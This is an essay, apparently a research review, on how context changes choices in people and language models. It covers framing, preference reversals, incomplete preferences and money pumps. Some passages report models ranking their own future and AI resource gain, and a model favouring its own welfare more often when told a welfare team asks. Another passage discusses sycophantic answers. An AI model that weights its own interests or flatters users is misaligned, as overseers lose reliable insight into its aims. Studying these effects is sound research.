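The rise in the correlation from 0.32 to 0.67 may not be reliable. It was only about 2.3 standard errors, and the one later attempt listed in FORRT's public atlas of replications, under *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Part-Whole Question Sequences*, failed to replicate it. On a standard measure of the difference between two correlations, the original effect was 0.48 and the replication found −0.07, a small effect in the opposite direction. The replication figure compares the two question orders and does not test the joint introduction. But if asking about the relationship first does not raise the correlation, the introduction has no increase to cancel.

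Separate evidence for conversational inference comes from Strack, Schwarz and a colleague, who asked students to rate both their happiness and their satisfaction with life. When the two questions appeared in what looked like separate questionnaires from different researchers, the answers had a correlation of 0.96. When one researcher asked both questions together, the correlation fell to 0.75, and the students rated their happiness higher than their satisfaction. People don't usually ask the same question twice in a row, so the students apparently looked for a difference between the two words.

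Repeating a question word for word can have the same effect. In a classic test of whether children understand number, an experimenter shows a child two equal rows of objects, asks whether they have the same number, spreads one row out and asks again. Many young children then pick the longer row. In a 1974 version, a "naughty teddy bear" moved the objects instead. Of 80 children, 13 gave the right answer when the experimenter had moved the objects and 50 did when the bear had. If the experimenter deliberately changes the length of a row and repeats the question, a child can reasonably suppose it is now about length. The same problem arises when a researcher checks a model's consistency by asking a question twice in one conversation, because in ordinary use a person who repeats a question is often dissatisfied with the first answer.

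Conversational inference does not explain every change in people's answers. Schwarz and Strack, who did the most to show that people draw inferences from questionnaires, later reported that people's ratings of their life satisfaction can change after they find a dime or after a soccer match (Schwarz and Strack, 1999). A dime carries no information about what the interviewer means and very little about how one's life is going. When people answer the same question twice within an hour, their answers correlate at no more than about 0.60. Schwarz and Strack conclude that such results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the ratings directly reflect stable inner states.

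### When the list of options is informative

Under a common test of consistency, someone who picks x over y should not switch to y when z is also offered. In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, the economist Amartya Sen (1993) argues that such tests are incomplete, because nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

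A person choosing from a list may learn something from the list itself. Suppose a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant chooses salad over fish because she doesn't trust the kitchen with fish. The waiter then mentions that they also have fresh oysters. She doesn't want oysters, but a restaurant that serves them probably knows how to handle seafood, so she orders the fish. An observer who recorded only her choices would see a reversal, though both times she wanted the dish the kitchen does best.

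McKenzie and colleagues point to similar effects in consumer research. Adding a decoy, an option clearly worse than one of the others, can change which of the others people choose, perhaps because it gives them some idea of what is on the market. People can also take a default option as a recommendation. Similarly, if a user offers a model a choice between checking a spreadsheet and editing a letter, then adds "or go through my receipts", the model has reason to think the user is doing their accounts.

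Sen's argument also makes the inference reading harder to test. If we need to know the diner's aims to judge her choices, we can excuse almost any reversal by supposing a suitable aim. We usually have independent evidence about what a person wants, but a language model's choices are often most of the evidence we have about its aims. Someone who defends a reversal as inference should therefore be able to specify what the model learned and why that information favored the new answer.

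### What a model can learn from earlier turns

It helps to separate what an agent values from what it believes. In the usual theory of choice, the value of an option x in a context c is

U(x | c) = Σ_s P(s | c) V(x, s),

where s ranges over the possible situations, P(s | c) is how likely each one is given the context, and V(x, s) is how good x would be in that situation. Earlier turns can change P, and so reverse the ranking of two options, while V stays the same. In that case the preference between the options has changed only because the agent has applied the same values to new information.

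Earlier turns most clearly carry information when they state facts about the options. For example, a user might mention that a colleague wrote a summary yesterday, then ask the model whether it would rather write the summary or check some references. There is little point in writing a second summary, so the model can rank the tasks differently while using the same criteria for what makes a task worth doing.

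Earlier turns may also settle what the question means. After a discussion of deadlines, "which would you rather do?" may mean "which could you finish sooner?" After a discussion of creative writing, it may mean "which is more interesting?" A model that gives different answers in these two cases has not changed its preference, because it has answered different questions. A researcher can check this by spelling out the question in full, which should remove the difference if it comes only from ambiguity.

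What the asker wants is a harder case, because it can mean either what would help the user or which answer the user would like to hear. To be useful, a model can properly take the first into account, as it would a fact about the task. It might infer the second correctly and still be wrong to act on it, because the user's hopes are no evidence about what the model prefers. As with the designer dress, the information is real but has no bearing on the question. So showing that a sycophantic answer came from an accurate inference isn't enough to defend the inference reading.

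The hardest case is a model playing a role. If a user asks a model to play a miserly landlord, its answers about money describe the landlord, and the model's own preferences no more change than an actor's do when reading lines. Trhlik and colleagues found that exchange rates shifted between news articles, school essays and other settings. Role-playing might explain part of this, if the models were reproducing what people typically write in each setting. But suppose a company assigns a model a role for months, and the role governs which tasks it accepts and how it does them. If preferences are dispositions to choose, the role has then changed the model's preferences. We could still describe the model as having fixed preferences, each conditional on a role, but that would let us predict its choices only in roles where we had already observed it.

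### A worked example

Suppose a user needs either a table of sales figures cleaned up or a letter to customers drafted, and the model thinks the two equally likely. The user asks which task it would rather do. The model values doing the needed task at 1 and the other at 0, but it also slightly likes writing, which adds 0.2 to the letter whether or not the user needs it. The expected value is then 0.5 for the table and 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 for the letter, so the model picks the letter.

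Now suppose that the user had earlier asked several questions about rounding and missing entries. Those turns are four times as likely if the user needs the table as if the user needs the letter. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by four:

1:1 × 4:1 = 4:1,

which is a probability of 80%. The table is now worth 0.8 and the letter 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, so the model picks the table. Its answer has reversed, but the 1, the 0 and the 0.2 are what they were before.

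The reversal depends on the earlier turns being evidence of which task the user needs. If the model learns that a program drew those turns at random from a file of old conversations, they are equally likely whichever task the user needs. The odds then return to even, and the model should go back to the letter. If it still picks the table, that evidence can no longer explain its answer.

The model may also be unsure whether the earlier turns came from a real user or a random draw. Suppose the turns had a 40% chance of appearing if a real user needed the table, 10% if a real user needed the letter, and 25% if they were drawn at random. A model that thinks a random draw is 50% likely should average these, giving 32.5% for the table and 17.5% for the letter. The probability that the user needs the table is then 65%. With these values the answer switches at 60%, so the model should still pick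 the table. The earlier turns can therefore still matter even when the model strongly suspects that the conversation is artificial.

### Contexts that experimenters assign at random

The main objection is that experimenters usually assign contexts at random. A coin toss, rather than a speaker's opinion, determines whether a participant reads "75% lean" or "25% fat", so the wording carries no information about the beef. McKenzie and colleagues accept this, but reply that people choose their words for reasons in everyday conversation, and participants respond as they would there. Participants usually have no way of knowing that the wording was chosen at random, so they can reasonably treat it as meaningful.

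Schwarz and three colleagues repeated a study in which people read about a man who enjoys carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles, then estimate how likely he is to be an engineer. The man came from a group in which only 30% of people were engineers. When participants believed that a psychologist had written the description, their average estimate was 76%. When they believed that a computer had assembled the same sentences at random from a file about the man, the average was 40%.

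Schwarz describes a similar result for order. In experiments by Krosnick, Li and Lehman, people gave more weight to whichever piece of information came last, perhaps because speakers tend to save the important point for the end. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers told people that the order was random, and therefore uninformative. This is good evidence that an order effect can come from inference.

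The résumé experiment by Yin and colleagues is much harder to explain this way. The models' preference for one position over the other reversed between excellent and weak candidates. A habit among recruiters of listing their favorite first, or last, would explain this only if the habit changed with the quality of the applicants, and nobody has shown that it does.

McKenzie and colleagues also draw on the psychologist David Funder's distinction between an error, which is a departure from a rule of rationality in a situation that an experimenter has constructed, and a mistake, which is a consequential failure in the real world. People can make an error without making a mistake, as visual illusions show. In one illusion, two tabletops on a page have exactly the same shape, but one looks longer because the drawing contains depth cues. Misjudging them is an error, but the habit behind it helps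 people see real tables correctly. A man who lost his sight at age three and regained it some forty years later did not experience such illusions, because he was bad at judging depth.

Funder argued that errors need not imply mistakes. McKenzie and colleagues go further and argue that typical framing effects are not errors, partly because wording often carries information and partly because people may have no complete ranking of the options to violate. They add that many people don't regard the effects as errors. One of their experiments described a doctor who could tell a patient either that a treatment cures 80% of patients or that 20% remain sick. Just over half of participants thought being influenced by the doctor's choice of words was in the patient's interest, and reading arguments for and against made no significant difference.

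Funder's distinction is a weaker defense for language models than for people. A model's laboratory test and its ordinary work both consist of text, and some real uses closely resemble the test. For example, a company that has a model compare pairs of résumés in random order is repeating the experiment with real applicants. If the order affects the model's choice, that is a mistake in Funder's sense, even if the same habit might be useful in conversation. The defense is stronger when the model is chatting with a person who chose every word.

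Leakage does not yet explain one famous framing effect. In a problem by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. One program would save 200 for certain, and another has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people choose the certain option. When the same programs are described in terms of deaths, so that 400 die for certain or there is a two-thirds chance that all 600 die, most people take the gamble. Each version describes both programs in the same terms, so it is unclear why mentioning lives saved would recommend the certain one. Sher and McKenzie found a partial clue when they gave people the full facts and asked them to describe the programs to a committee. Of those who preferred the certain option, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. But most people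 described the gamble in terms of both lives saved and deaths, which the original problem does not do. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not established leakage for choices of this type.

Even when wording carries information, people are only partly sensitive to how much. Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025), in *From preference shifts to information leaks*, ran six experiments with 1,211 participants to test whether framing effects shrink when the wording is less informative. In some conditions the speaker had little freedom to choose the wording. In others the speaker was competing with the listener and so was not a source to trust. Competition consistently reduced the effect, which agrees with Leong's (2018) finding that listeners stop drawing different inferences from different wordings when they are competing with the speaker. Limiting the speaker's choice reduced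 the effect only sometimes, mainly when the same people saw both wordings. If framing effects came entirely from sound inference, limiting that choice should have removed them, because a speaker who has no choice of words reveals nothing by using them.

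## The case that preferences are formed when the question is asked

Some framing effects persist when the wording carries no information, so inference from context cannot fully explain them. Many psychologists who study decisions think that people often have no existing ranking of the options. In their view, people know some of the things they care about, and when asked to choose, they work out an answer from whichever of those things come to mind.

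*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) borrows a joke about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says "they ain't nothing till I call them". People who accept the construction reading think preferences are like the third umpire's pitches and don't exist until the question is asked, at least when the choice is complex or unfamiliar.

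### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

The idea owes a lot to a set of gambling experiments. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, had 173 students choose between two bets in each of several pairs. One pair was:

- a safer bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a riskier bet, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

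The average payoffs are almost identical:

0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95

0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94

About an hour later, the students imagined that they owned a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for. Someone with a settled value for each bet should ask more for the one they had chosen. Across six pairs, the students chose the safer bet about half the time, but in 83% of those cases they put a higher price on the riskier one. When they had chosen the riskier bet, they put a higher price on the safer one only 6% of the time.

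Indifference does not explain this. The students also rated how strongly they preferred each bet they chose, from 1 (slightly) to 4 (very strongly). When they chose the safer bet, their ratings averaged 3.10 if they later contradicted themselves and 3.06 if they stayed consistent.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think people arrive at the two answers in different ways. To price a bet, people start with the amount they could win and adjust it downward, but not far enough. The safer bet's $4 needs hardly any adjustment, whereas the riskier bet's $16 needs a lot. The students' prices for the riskier bets averaged $3.56 more than the bets were worth. When people choose between two bets, they have no such starting point and pay more attention to the probabilities. In a later test of this explanation, described by Slovic, researchers replaced the cash prizes with things like a dinner for two or a week's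 pass to the local movie theaters. Reversals fell from 41% to 24%, presumably because a dinner doesn't suggest a dollar figure to start from.

Slovic draws on John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson, who describe people as switching between methods to suit the task. Someone may start from a prominent number and adjust it, ignore whatever the options have in common, or choose by the most important attribute alone. The method depends on things like time pressure, the task's complexity and the form the answer has to take.

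A study of highway safety programs shows how much the way a question is asked can affect the preferences people express. When people chose between two programs, 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programs with one figure missing and filled in a number that would make the two equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the program that saved more lives. People making a choice can decide that lives matter more than money, but to fill in the number they have to work out how much more.

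### Arbitrary prices and sensible comparisons

Answers formed when the question is asked can still be orderly. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard, a trackball and two bottles of wine. For each product, students were asked whether they would buy it at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then the most they would pay for it. The students knew that either answer might commit them to buying one of the products, and the rules gave them no reason to misstate what they would pay.

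Students with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95% of students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the highly rated wine above the ordinary one. They seemed to know which products they preferred without knowing what any of them was worth. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis later tried the same method on ordinary products and found very weak effects, so a $40 gap may be unusual.

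Ariely and colleagues suggest that people have a range of acceptable prices. Suppose someone would pay between $5 and $30 for an ordinary wine and between $10 and $50 for a rare one. Her values don't determine whether she would pay $25 for the ordinary wine, so an irrelevant number may influence her decision. But once she has said yes, she can hardly refuse to pay $25 for the rare one. Her later answers are consistent with a first answer that was partly arbitrary.

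In another experiment, 90 students said how much they would need to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise for up to ten minutes. Those with high social security numbers asked for $5.76 on average, and those with low numbers asked for $3.55. Both groups wanted more money for longer noises. The students then ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as just missing a bus or finding that the milk has gone bad. Their social security numbers made no significant difference to this ranking. The numbers changed the price students put on the noise, apparently without changing how unpleasant they found it.

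A further experiment makes it hard to argue that the students took such numbers as information. Students heard three different noises, each with a suggested payment. Some saw 10, 50 and 90 cents, and others saw 90, 50 and 10. By the third noise everyone had seen the same three amounts, but the students who started at 10 cents asked for 45 cents on average, while those who started at 90 asked for 63. If they had treated the amounts as evidence of what such noises are worth, the order should not have mattered.

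### Options that a person's values leave unranked

The standard theory of choice assumes that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, a person either prefers one or values them exactly equally. McKenzie and colleagues see no reason why a rational person's preferences must be complete. Someone may value a hat at somewhere between $10 and $20, with no exact price at which they value the hat and the money equally. If a person's preferences don't rank two options, and their choice changes with how the options are described, neither choice is worse by that person's own values. A series of such choices can go wrong if the person ignores the earlier ones, but no single choice has to be a mistake.

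Having no ranking between two options is easy to confuse with valuing them equally. One way to tell the difference is the small-improvement test, which makes one option slightly better. Someone who valued the two exactly equally will now prefer the improved one, while someone who had no ranking may still have none.

McKenzie and colleagues give a numerical example, which we can apply to apartments. Suppose a person scores apartments for location and size, and thinks a point of location is worth between two and three points of size. Call this exchange rate w. An apartment's value is then w × location + size.

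- (5, 5) beats (4, 6) by w − 1, which is between 1 and 2. The first apartment is better whatever w is.
- (5, 5) beats (4, 7.5) by w − 2.5, which is between −0.5 and 0.5. The person's values do not rank the two.
- (5, 5) beats (4, 7.6) by w − 2.6, which is between −0.6 and 0.4. The two are still unranked, although (4, 7.6) is clearly better than (4, 7.5).

If w were exactly 2.5, then (5, 5) and (4, 7.5) would be tied, and the extra 0.1 would settle the matter.

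The example also shows how much context dependence this view permits. A person who has just been stuck in traffic may be thinking about location, and may choose (5, 5) over (4, 7.5) even if they would have chosen (4, 7.5) the day before. That is reasonable because both choices fit their values. But neither the traffic nor a conversation about the appeal of spacious kitchens could justify choosing (4, 6) over (5, 5).

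The apartment hunter's values are imprecise. Values can also conflict, as in Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student who felt a duty to society to leave France and fight the Nazis, and a duty as a son to stay with his mother. Knowing exactly how strong each duty was might not have helped, because he had no principle for weighing one against the other. A description of the choice that brought his mother to mind might have led him to stay, and that would not obviously have been an error. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that the theory of rational choice under such conflicts is far from settled.

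Incomplete preferences do not excuse all of the inconsistencies in models. The MINT researchers looked for cycles in which a model prefers A to B but then chooses B over an improved version of A. A model with no ranking of A and B would not have clearly preferred A in the first place. A better candidate for an incomplete preference is GPT-4o's choice between a car and $3,000, where it picked whichever came first. One could test whether this was a tie by raising the amount to $3,100 and checking whether the model then took the money in both orders. If it did not, the pair might be unranked, or position might be overriding a weak preference.

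### Practice and noise as rival explanations

The economist Charles Plott argued that people do have stable preferences but need practice to discover them. In his view, their answers to an unfamiliar question are full of errors, which fade as they gain experience and see the results of their choices. Plott had earlier tried to eliminate preference reversals. According to Slovic, Plott and David Grether listed 13 possible objections to the original experiments and designed their own experiments to address them, but the reversals persisted.

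Other researchers eventually got rid of them in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. This supports Plott somewhat, but people who lose money whenever their answers conflict will learn to give consistent answers whether or not they had a stable preference to discover.

The noise experiments count against Plott's view. In one of them, students set a price nine times, hearing the noise again whenever they agreed to a price. Those who had first considered a payment of 50 cents asked for 60 cents on average, while those who had considered 10 cents asked for 40. The gap did not close with practice. When other students bid against each other in auctions, the bids within each group grew closer, but groups that had started from $1 did not converge with groups that had started from 10 cents. The $1 groups ended up earning 59 cents per noise and the 10-cent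 groups 8 cents. If practice reveals a stable price, the groups should have moved toward it, though nine rounds may be too few.

Lichtenstein and Slovic found that their data could not fit a simple model in which people have stable preferences but report them with random errors. In the model, a student truly prefers the safer bet with probability p, and each task has its own fixed error rate. To fit the data, p(1 − p) would have to equal 0.295, but its largest possible value is 0.25.

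That calculation assumes that everyone is equally prone to slips. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, let people differ in both their preferences and their errors. In their most basic version, each person only has to be more likely than not to favor the same bet in both tasks. This allows surprisingly large gaps. Suppose 60% of people prefer the safer bet. They choose it 95% of the time, but their prices favor it only 55% of the time. The other 40% choose it 45% of the time, and their prices favor it 5% of the time. The safer bet then wins

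0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 45% = 75% of choices, and

0.6 × 55% + 0.4 × 5% = 35% of price comparisons,

although nobody's preference has changed.

O'Donoghue and colleagues compared this theory with 323 earlier experiments and 424 experiments from two recent papers. Even under their strictest assumptions, 80% to 90% of the experiments were consistent with stable preferences. A gap between the average choice and the average price is therefore much weaker evidence for constructed preferences than many researchers thought.

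However, the recent papers also recorded each person's choices and prices, which allowed a more powerful test. That test rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of data. The data also gave little support to the explanation based on inflated prices for risky bets, since people were more cautious when choosing in about half of the groups and more cautious when setting prices in the other half. The test assumes that preferences and errors follow normal distributions, so the rejections may partly reflect a failure of that assumption.

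Individual cases can be more telling than averages. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed a student who had chosen a safe bet over a risky one three times out of three. He priced the safe bet at 400 points every time, and the risky one at 500, 650 and 550. If he had been making random errors around a stable preference, we would expect at least one of his answers to break the pattern. (The experimenter reminded participants of their earlier answers before the last round, so that round is weaker evidence.)

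### What a constructed preference would be in a model

A language model computes every answer when someone asks the question, including the answer to 7 × 8, so saying that it constructs its preferences is not very informative. The question is whether something lasting constrains the result. A deployed model's weights, the numbers set in training, usually stay the same between conversations, while the text in the context window changes. A more useful version of the construction reading is that the weights make the model sensitive to certain considerations, and the context affects how much each one counts.

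We can write the advantage of option x over option y in context c as

D(c) = Σ_k a_k(c) d_k,

where d_k is how much better x is on consideration k, and a_k(c) is how much that consideration counts in context c. In the earlier example of the sales table and the letter, the context changed what the model believed and left its values alone. Here the context changes the importance of the considerations themselves, within limits.

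D stays positive in every context if x is better in every respect, or far better on something that always counts for a lot. But if x is better in some respects and y in others, and they nearly balance, a small change in emphasis can reverse the choice. Context should therefore affect close comparisons, and subjective ones where no standard fixes how much each consideration counts, but not lopsided ones.

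The answer might also reflect nothing lasting. Survey researchers call this a non-attitude. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who were asked the same political question months apart gave nearly random answers. They apparently had no opinion but answered anyway.

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to the people who compare or rate a chatbot's replies so that developers can train it to produce replies like the ones the raters favor. If a rater gives very different scores to a routine greeting, there was probably nothing in it to have a view about, so the scores reflect a non-attitude. If the scores vary for a reply that people could reasonably judge by several standards, the rater may be constructing a preference, and the scores still carry some information. Someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference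 for A, unless the variation follows something irrelevant, such as which reply came first.

In an analysis of two existing datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues found that leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, so these raters were not just adding noise that averages out.

They suggest asking the same question again later, rewording it and changing the order. We learn little by simply asking a language model again, because at temperature 0 even an arbitrary answer will come back almost unchanged. It is better evidence of something lasting if a model's answers to some questions predict its answers to others. The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted predicted held-out choices, so those choices cannot all have been non-attitudes.

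### The same choices in five settings

The experiment by Trhlik and colleagues is a good test of the prediction about close comparisons because it varied the surrounding task while keeping the options the same. In every setting except the bare question, the prompt began with a line naming the task and ended with a line asking the model to reason within it. The model could write up to 768 tokens before picking A or B. The five models made more than 1.2 million choices, and each pair of options appeared in both orders.

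As predicted, the broad ordering of the 50 outcomes held, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between settings. But on average, 61% of outcomes differed significantly in rank between at least two settings. The table shows how much the ranks moved for each kind of outcome. The last column is the share of comparisons between two settings in which an outcome's rank changed significantly.

| Kind of outcome | Average change in rank | Significant changes |
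|---|---|---|
| Animals saved | 3.1 | 34% |
| Human lives | 2.9 | 24% |
| The model's own future | 2.7 | 22% |
| Money gained or owed | 2.1 | 20% |
| AI systems gaining resources | 2.7 | 19% |
| World events | 1.4 | 7% |

Preferences about world events, which included nuclear war and a cure for Alzheimer's disease, changed least. A school essay and a Reddit post would understandably express the same view of nuclear war, but whether to save 100 dogs or 100 elephants is less obvious.

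The models also compared 15 countries on four subjective traits, such as having cooler people or better vibes, and on two traits with standard measures, democracy and life expectancy. Trhlik and colleagues tested whether a model's choices differed between each pair of settings, and found significant differences in 40% of the tests on subjective traits and 31% of those on factual ones. The gap between the average ranks of the Global North and the Global South changed by 1.9 places on subjective traits and 0.4 on factual ones.

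Noise is unlikely to explain these shifts. For Llama-3.3-70B, changing the task made a significant difference in 37% of tests, compared with 10% for rewording the question and 5%, about the rate expected by chance, for changing the temperature. All five models also shifted in the same direction, toward the Global South, when writing a video script.

But an average of 31% is high for questions of fact. A bigger problem is that Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model most sensitive to context, showed the reverse of the predicted pattern. Its choices differed in 14 of 20 tests on factual traits but only 19 of 40 on subjective ones. The other four models together fit the prediction better, with differences in 21% of factual tests and 38% of subjective ones.

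Some of the factual questions may have been close. Japan and Switzerland have almost the same life expectancy, so a model that is unsure which is higher might guess differently in different settings. The gap between North and South moved only a little, which suggests that many of the changed answers were on close questions like this. Answers about democracy also depend partly on how it is defined. Still, the life expectancy question has a right answer, and a model that changes its answer with the setting is wrong in at least one setting. Incomplete preferences allow a model's choices to vary between settings, but they don't justify varying its answers about facts.

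Claude's ranking of sums of money also changed with the setting. More money is better than less, so these comparisons should be among the most lopsided on the list. Yet the rank correlation between two settings fell as low as 0.60, mainly because Claude ranked debts higher when writing for Reddit. A large debt may make a better Reddit post. If so, Claude was choosing material for a post, and its answers are weak evidence of which outcome it would prefer.

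The exchange rates moved more than the ordering. If outcome A has a utility of 2 and outcome B a utility of 1, then A is worth two of B. If the utilities are 2.5 and 0.5 in another setting, A is worth five of B, so the exchange rate is 2.5 times as large even though A ranks higher in both settings. For every pair of outcomes, Trhlik and colleagues calculated this rate in each of the five settings and divided the largest by the smallest, which gave the median of 2.47. Similarly, the students agreed that the keyboard was worth more than the trackball but disagreed widely about the price of either.

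The figure of 2.47 makes the rates look somewhat less stable than they are. The largest of five estimates divided by the smallest can never be below 1, so sampling error alone pushes it up. A ratio also varies widely when the utility in its denominator is near zero. Between pairs of settings, the typical change was 1.55-fold, and the rate between money and human lives varied 1.89-fold. These differences are still large for anyone who wants to report how a model values a life. In the school essay setting, Claude ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other three settings.

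The experiment is only a weak test of the construction reading, because almost any disturbance will reorder options that are close together. A fixed bias or a change in what the model thinks the reader wants would also reorder them. Trhlik and colleagues say they did not try to separate changes in a model's preferences from changes in its inferences about what users expect.

### Who is asking

Trhlik and colleagues cite one earlier result on context and pairwise choices. It comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), the document in which the company reports its tests of the model. Anthropic asked the model to choose between two situations. In one, the company made a change that the model had suggested for its own welfare. In the other, the model did something mildly helpful, such as saving a user a few hours of work.

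With a plain question, the model chose the welfare change 59% of the time. When the prompt began with a statement that the question came from Anthropic's model welfare team, the rate rose to 83% or 91% (the card gives both figures). Claude Opus 4.6 went from 47% to 80%, so mentioning the team changed which option it usually chose. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose only from 40% to 45%.

But when the alternative was to prevent a minor harm, such as a user receiving an insult, Mythos Preview chose the welfare change only 12% of the time, even with the welfare team mentioned. If the mention pushes the model toward its own welfare here too, it added at most 12 percentage points. This fits the prediction that context changes choices between closely matched options but not choices where one option is strongly preferred. It also fits the inference reading, since a welfare team presumably wants to know about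 the model's welfare and may be able to act on the answer.

Mythos Preview's answers were fairly steady within a given framing. Anthropic asked each question 30 times with different wordings and option orders, and the model gave something other than its most common answer 8% of the time. A researcher who varied only the wording and order would have concluded that its preferences were stable.

The card also describes a mismatch between what the model says it prefers and what it does, much like the mismatch between the students' choices and prices. Eleos AI Research, an outside group that studies AI welfare, found that Mythos Preview was largely consistent in reporting which tasks it preferred, but among harmless tasks, these reports only weakly predicted its choices. It said it preferred creative and complex tasks, yet it did not choose them over concrete and simple ones. But in Anthropic's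 own test, which had the model pick from pairs of tasks and complete its choice, the model favored difficult tasks more strongly than any earlier model tested. Eleos worked with earlier versions of the model, and the two tests may have used different tasks, so it is unclear whether the results differ because of the model or because of how each group asked.

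## What would make context dependence irrational

Claude Mythos Preview chose a change for its own welfare more often when the prompt mentioned Anthropic's welfare team. If the option was the same in both cases, the model was inconsistent. But if "a welfare change" and "a welfare change when the welfare team is asking" count as two different options, the model did not contradict itself. To call a changed answer irrational, we first have to decide which of these descriptions to allow.

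### How finely to describe the options

The philosopher John Broome illustrates the problem with a man called Maurice. Offered a choice between staying home and visiting Rome, Maurice stays home. Between Rome and mountaineering, he picks Rome. But between mountaineering and home he goes mountaineering, because staying home would make him look like a coward. His choices go in a circle, but we can straighten them out by splitting "home" into two options:

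home when the alternative is Rome > Rome > mountaineering > home when the alternative is mountaineering.

The same trick works for any set of choices if each option is written as (x, c), meaning x offered in context c. A preference for (x, c) over (y, c) cannot conflict with a preference for (y, c′) over (x, c′), because these are four different options. A model that always picks the second résumé would then count as consistent, and the invariance principle would not rule out any pattern of choices.

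Broome answers that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that could justify preferring one to the other. Maurice can reasonably care about being a coward, so his two ways of staying home are different outcomes. Nobody has a good reason to care whether a shuffled résumé landed on top, so hiring the candidate is the same outcome either way.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, adopts a similar rule and adds that Maurice cares about the cowardice, not the alternative itself. We could test this excuse by offering him a choice between mountaineering and a way of staying home that nobody would think cowardly. If he still went mountaineering, cowardice would not explain his choices, and his preferences would again be circular.

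In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome describes the view, named after David Hume, that no single preference can be irrational. Moderate Humeans add that some combinations of preferences are irrational. Broome argues that this position is unstable, because rules about combinations exclude nothing unless we also rule out some individual preferences, such as preferring whichever option is on top. If he is right, researchers who call a model incoherent are judging what a reasonable agent may care about as well as whether the model is consistent.

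Some philosophers find this too strict and would ask only whether the chooser really cares about the difference. That test works fairly well for Maurice, who can tell us about his fear of looking cowardly and probably shows it elsewhere in his life. For a model, the main evidence that it cares about position might be the same choices we are trying to explain.

### Choosing something worse in every respect

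Suppose a user asks a model to choose between two phone plans with the same coverage, one of which costs less and includes more data. If the model picks the other plan after a long chat about luxury brands, it violates dominance, the rule against choosing an option that is worse in some respects and better in none.

McKenzie and colleagues point out that dominance assumes neither complete preferences nor information equivalence, so the usual defenses of context dependence fail here. The plans are ranked, and the earlier chat could justify choosing the worse one only by revealing some further respect in which it was better. Almost nobody rejects dominance itself, but people can dispute which respects are relevant. For example, this user might enjoy having an expensive brand.

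Choices that each seem harmless can violate dominance when combined. McKenzie and colleagues cite a study in which Kahneman and Tversky produced such a pair by using people's tendency to avoid risks with gains and take them with losses. Suppose someone chooses a sure gain of $240 over a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Together, her choices give her a 25% chance of gaining $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options she rejected would have given her a 25% chance of gaining $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either case.

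Language models do well on simple tests of dominance. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* asked twelve models to choose between investments described by their expected return and risk. When one investment had a higher return and a lower risk, the models almost always favored it. But adding a third investment that was worse than both could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two over the other. The ranking usually stayed the same, so the change would affect a decision only when the model was close to indifferent.

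A harder test would use context that favors the worse option. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) tells models that people favor one of two equally valuable currencies. The models then choose between a lottery that always pays 10 units, in one currency or the other, and a guaranteed payment of as little as 5 units in the favored currency.

### Choices that go in a circle

Gustafsson tells the story of an academic in 1955 with three possible contracts: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). She prefers A to B and B to C, each time giving up a little money for prestige. But she prefers C to A, because the difference in pay is now large. She starts with A, and the dean charges $20 for each exchange:

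1. She pays $20 to exchange A for C.
2. She pays $20 to exchange C for B.
3. She pays $20 to exchange B for A.

She has the contract she started with and has lost $60. This is called a money pump, because the dean can start again.

If she knows all three offers are coming, she can escape. She can see that taking B would lead her to pay for A, and she prefers C to that, so she stops at C. But Gustafsson shows that changing the offers defeats this kind of foresight. Suppose the dean first offers to let her sign A and leave for $20. If she refuses, he will offer to exchange A for B, and if she refuses that, to exchange A for C, both for free. She reasons backward:

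- At the last offer she would take C, since she prefers it to A.
- Refusing B therefore means getting C, so she would take B.
- Refusing to pay therefore means getting B, and she prefers A to B even after paying $20.

So she pays $20 to keep a contract that she could have kept for nothing by refusing every offer.

The argument assumes that her preferences stay the same and that she learns nothing between offers. If she heard after the first exchange that assistant professors were about to lose their jobs, paying to leave C would be sensible. Gustafsson claims that rational preferences would not lead to this loss in any possible situation, so he does not need to assume that anyone is likely to meet such a dean. Some philosophers reply that a rational person can make a plan and stick to it, but Gustafsson disputes this.

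An order effect can also produce a money pump if the other party controls the order. GPT-4o picked whichever option was labeled A when choosing between $3,000 and a car. If it traded the same way, a trader could label the car A and exchange it for the model's $3,000, then label $2,980 as A and take the car back. Each round would cost the model $20. The losses would be limited, because GPT-4o chose the car in both orders when the alternative was $1,000.

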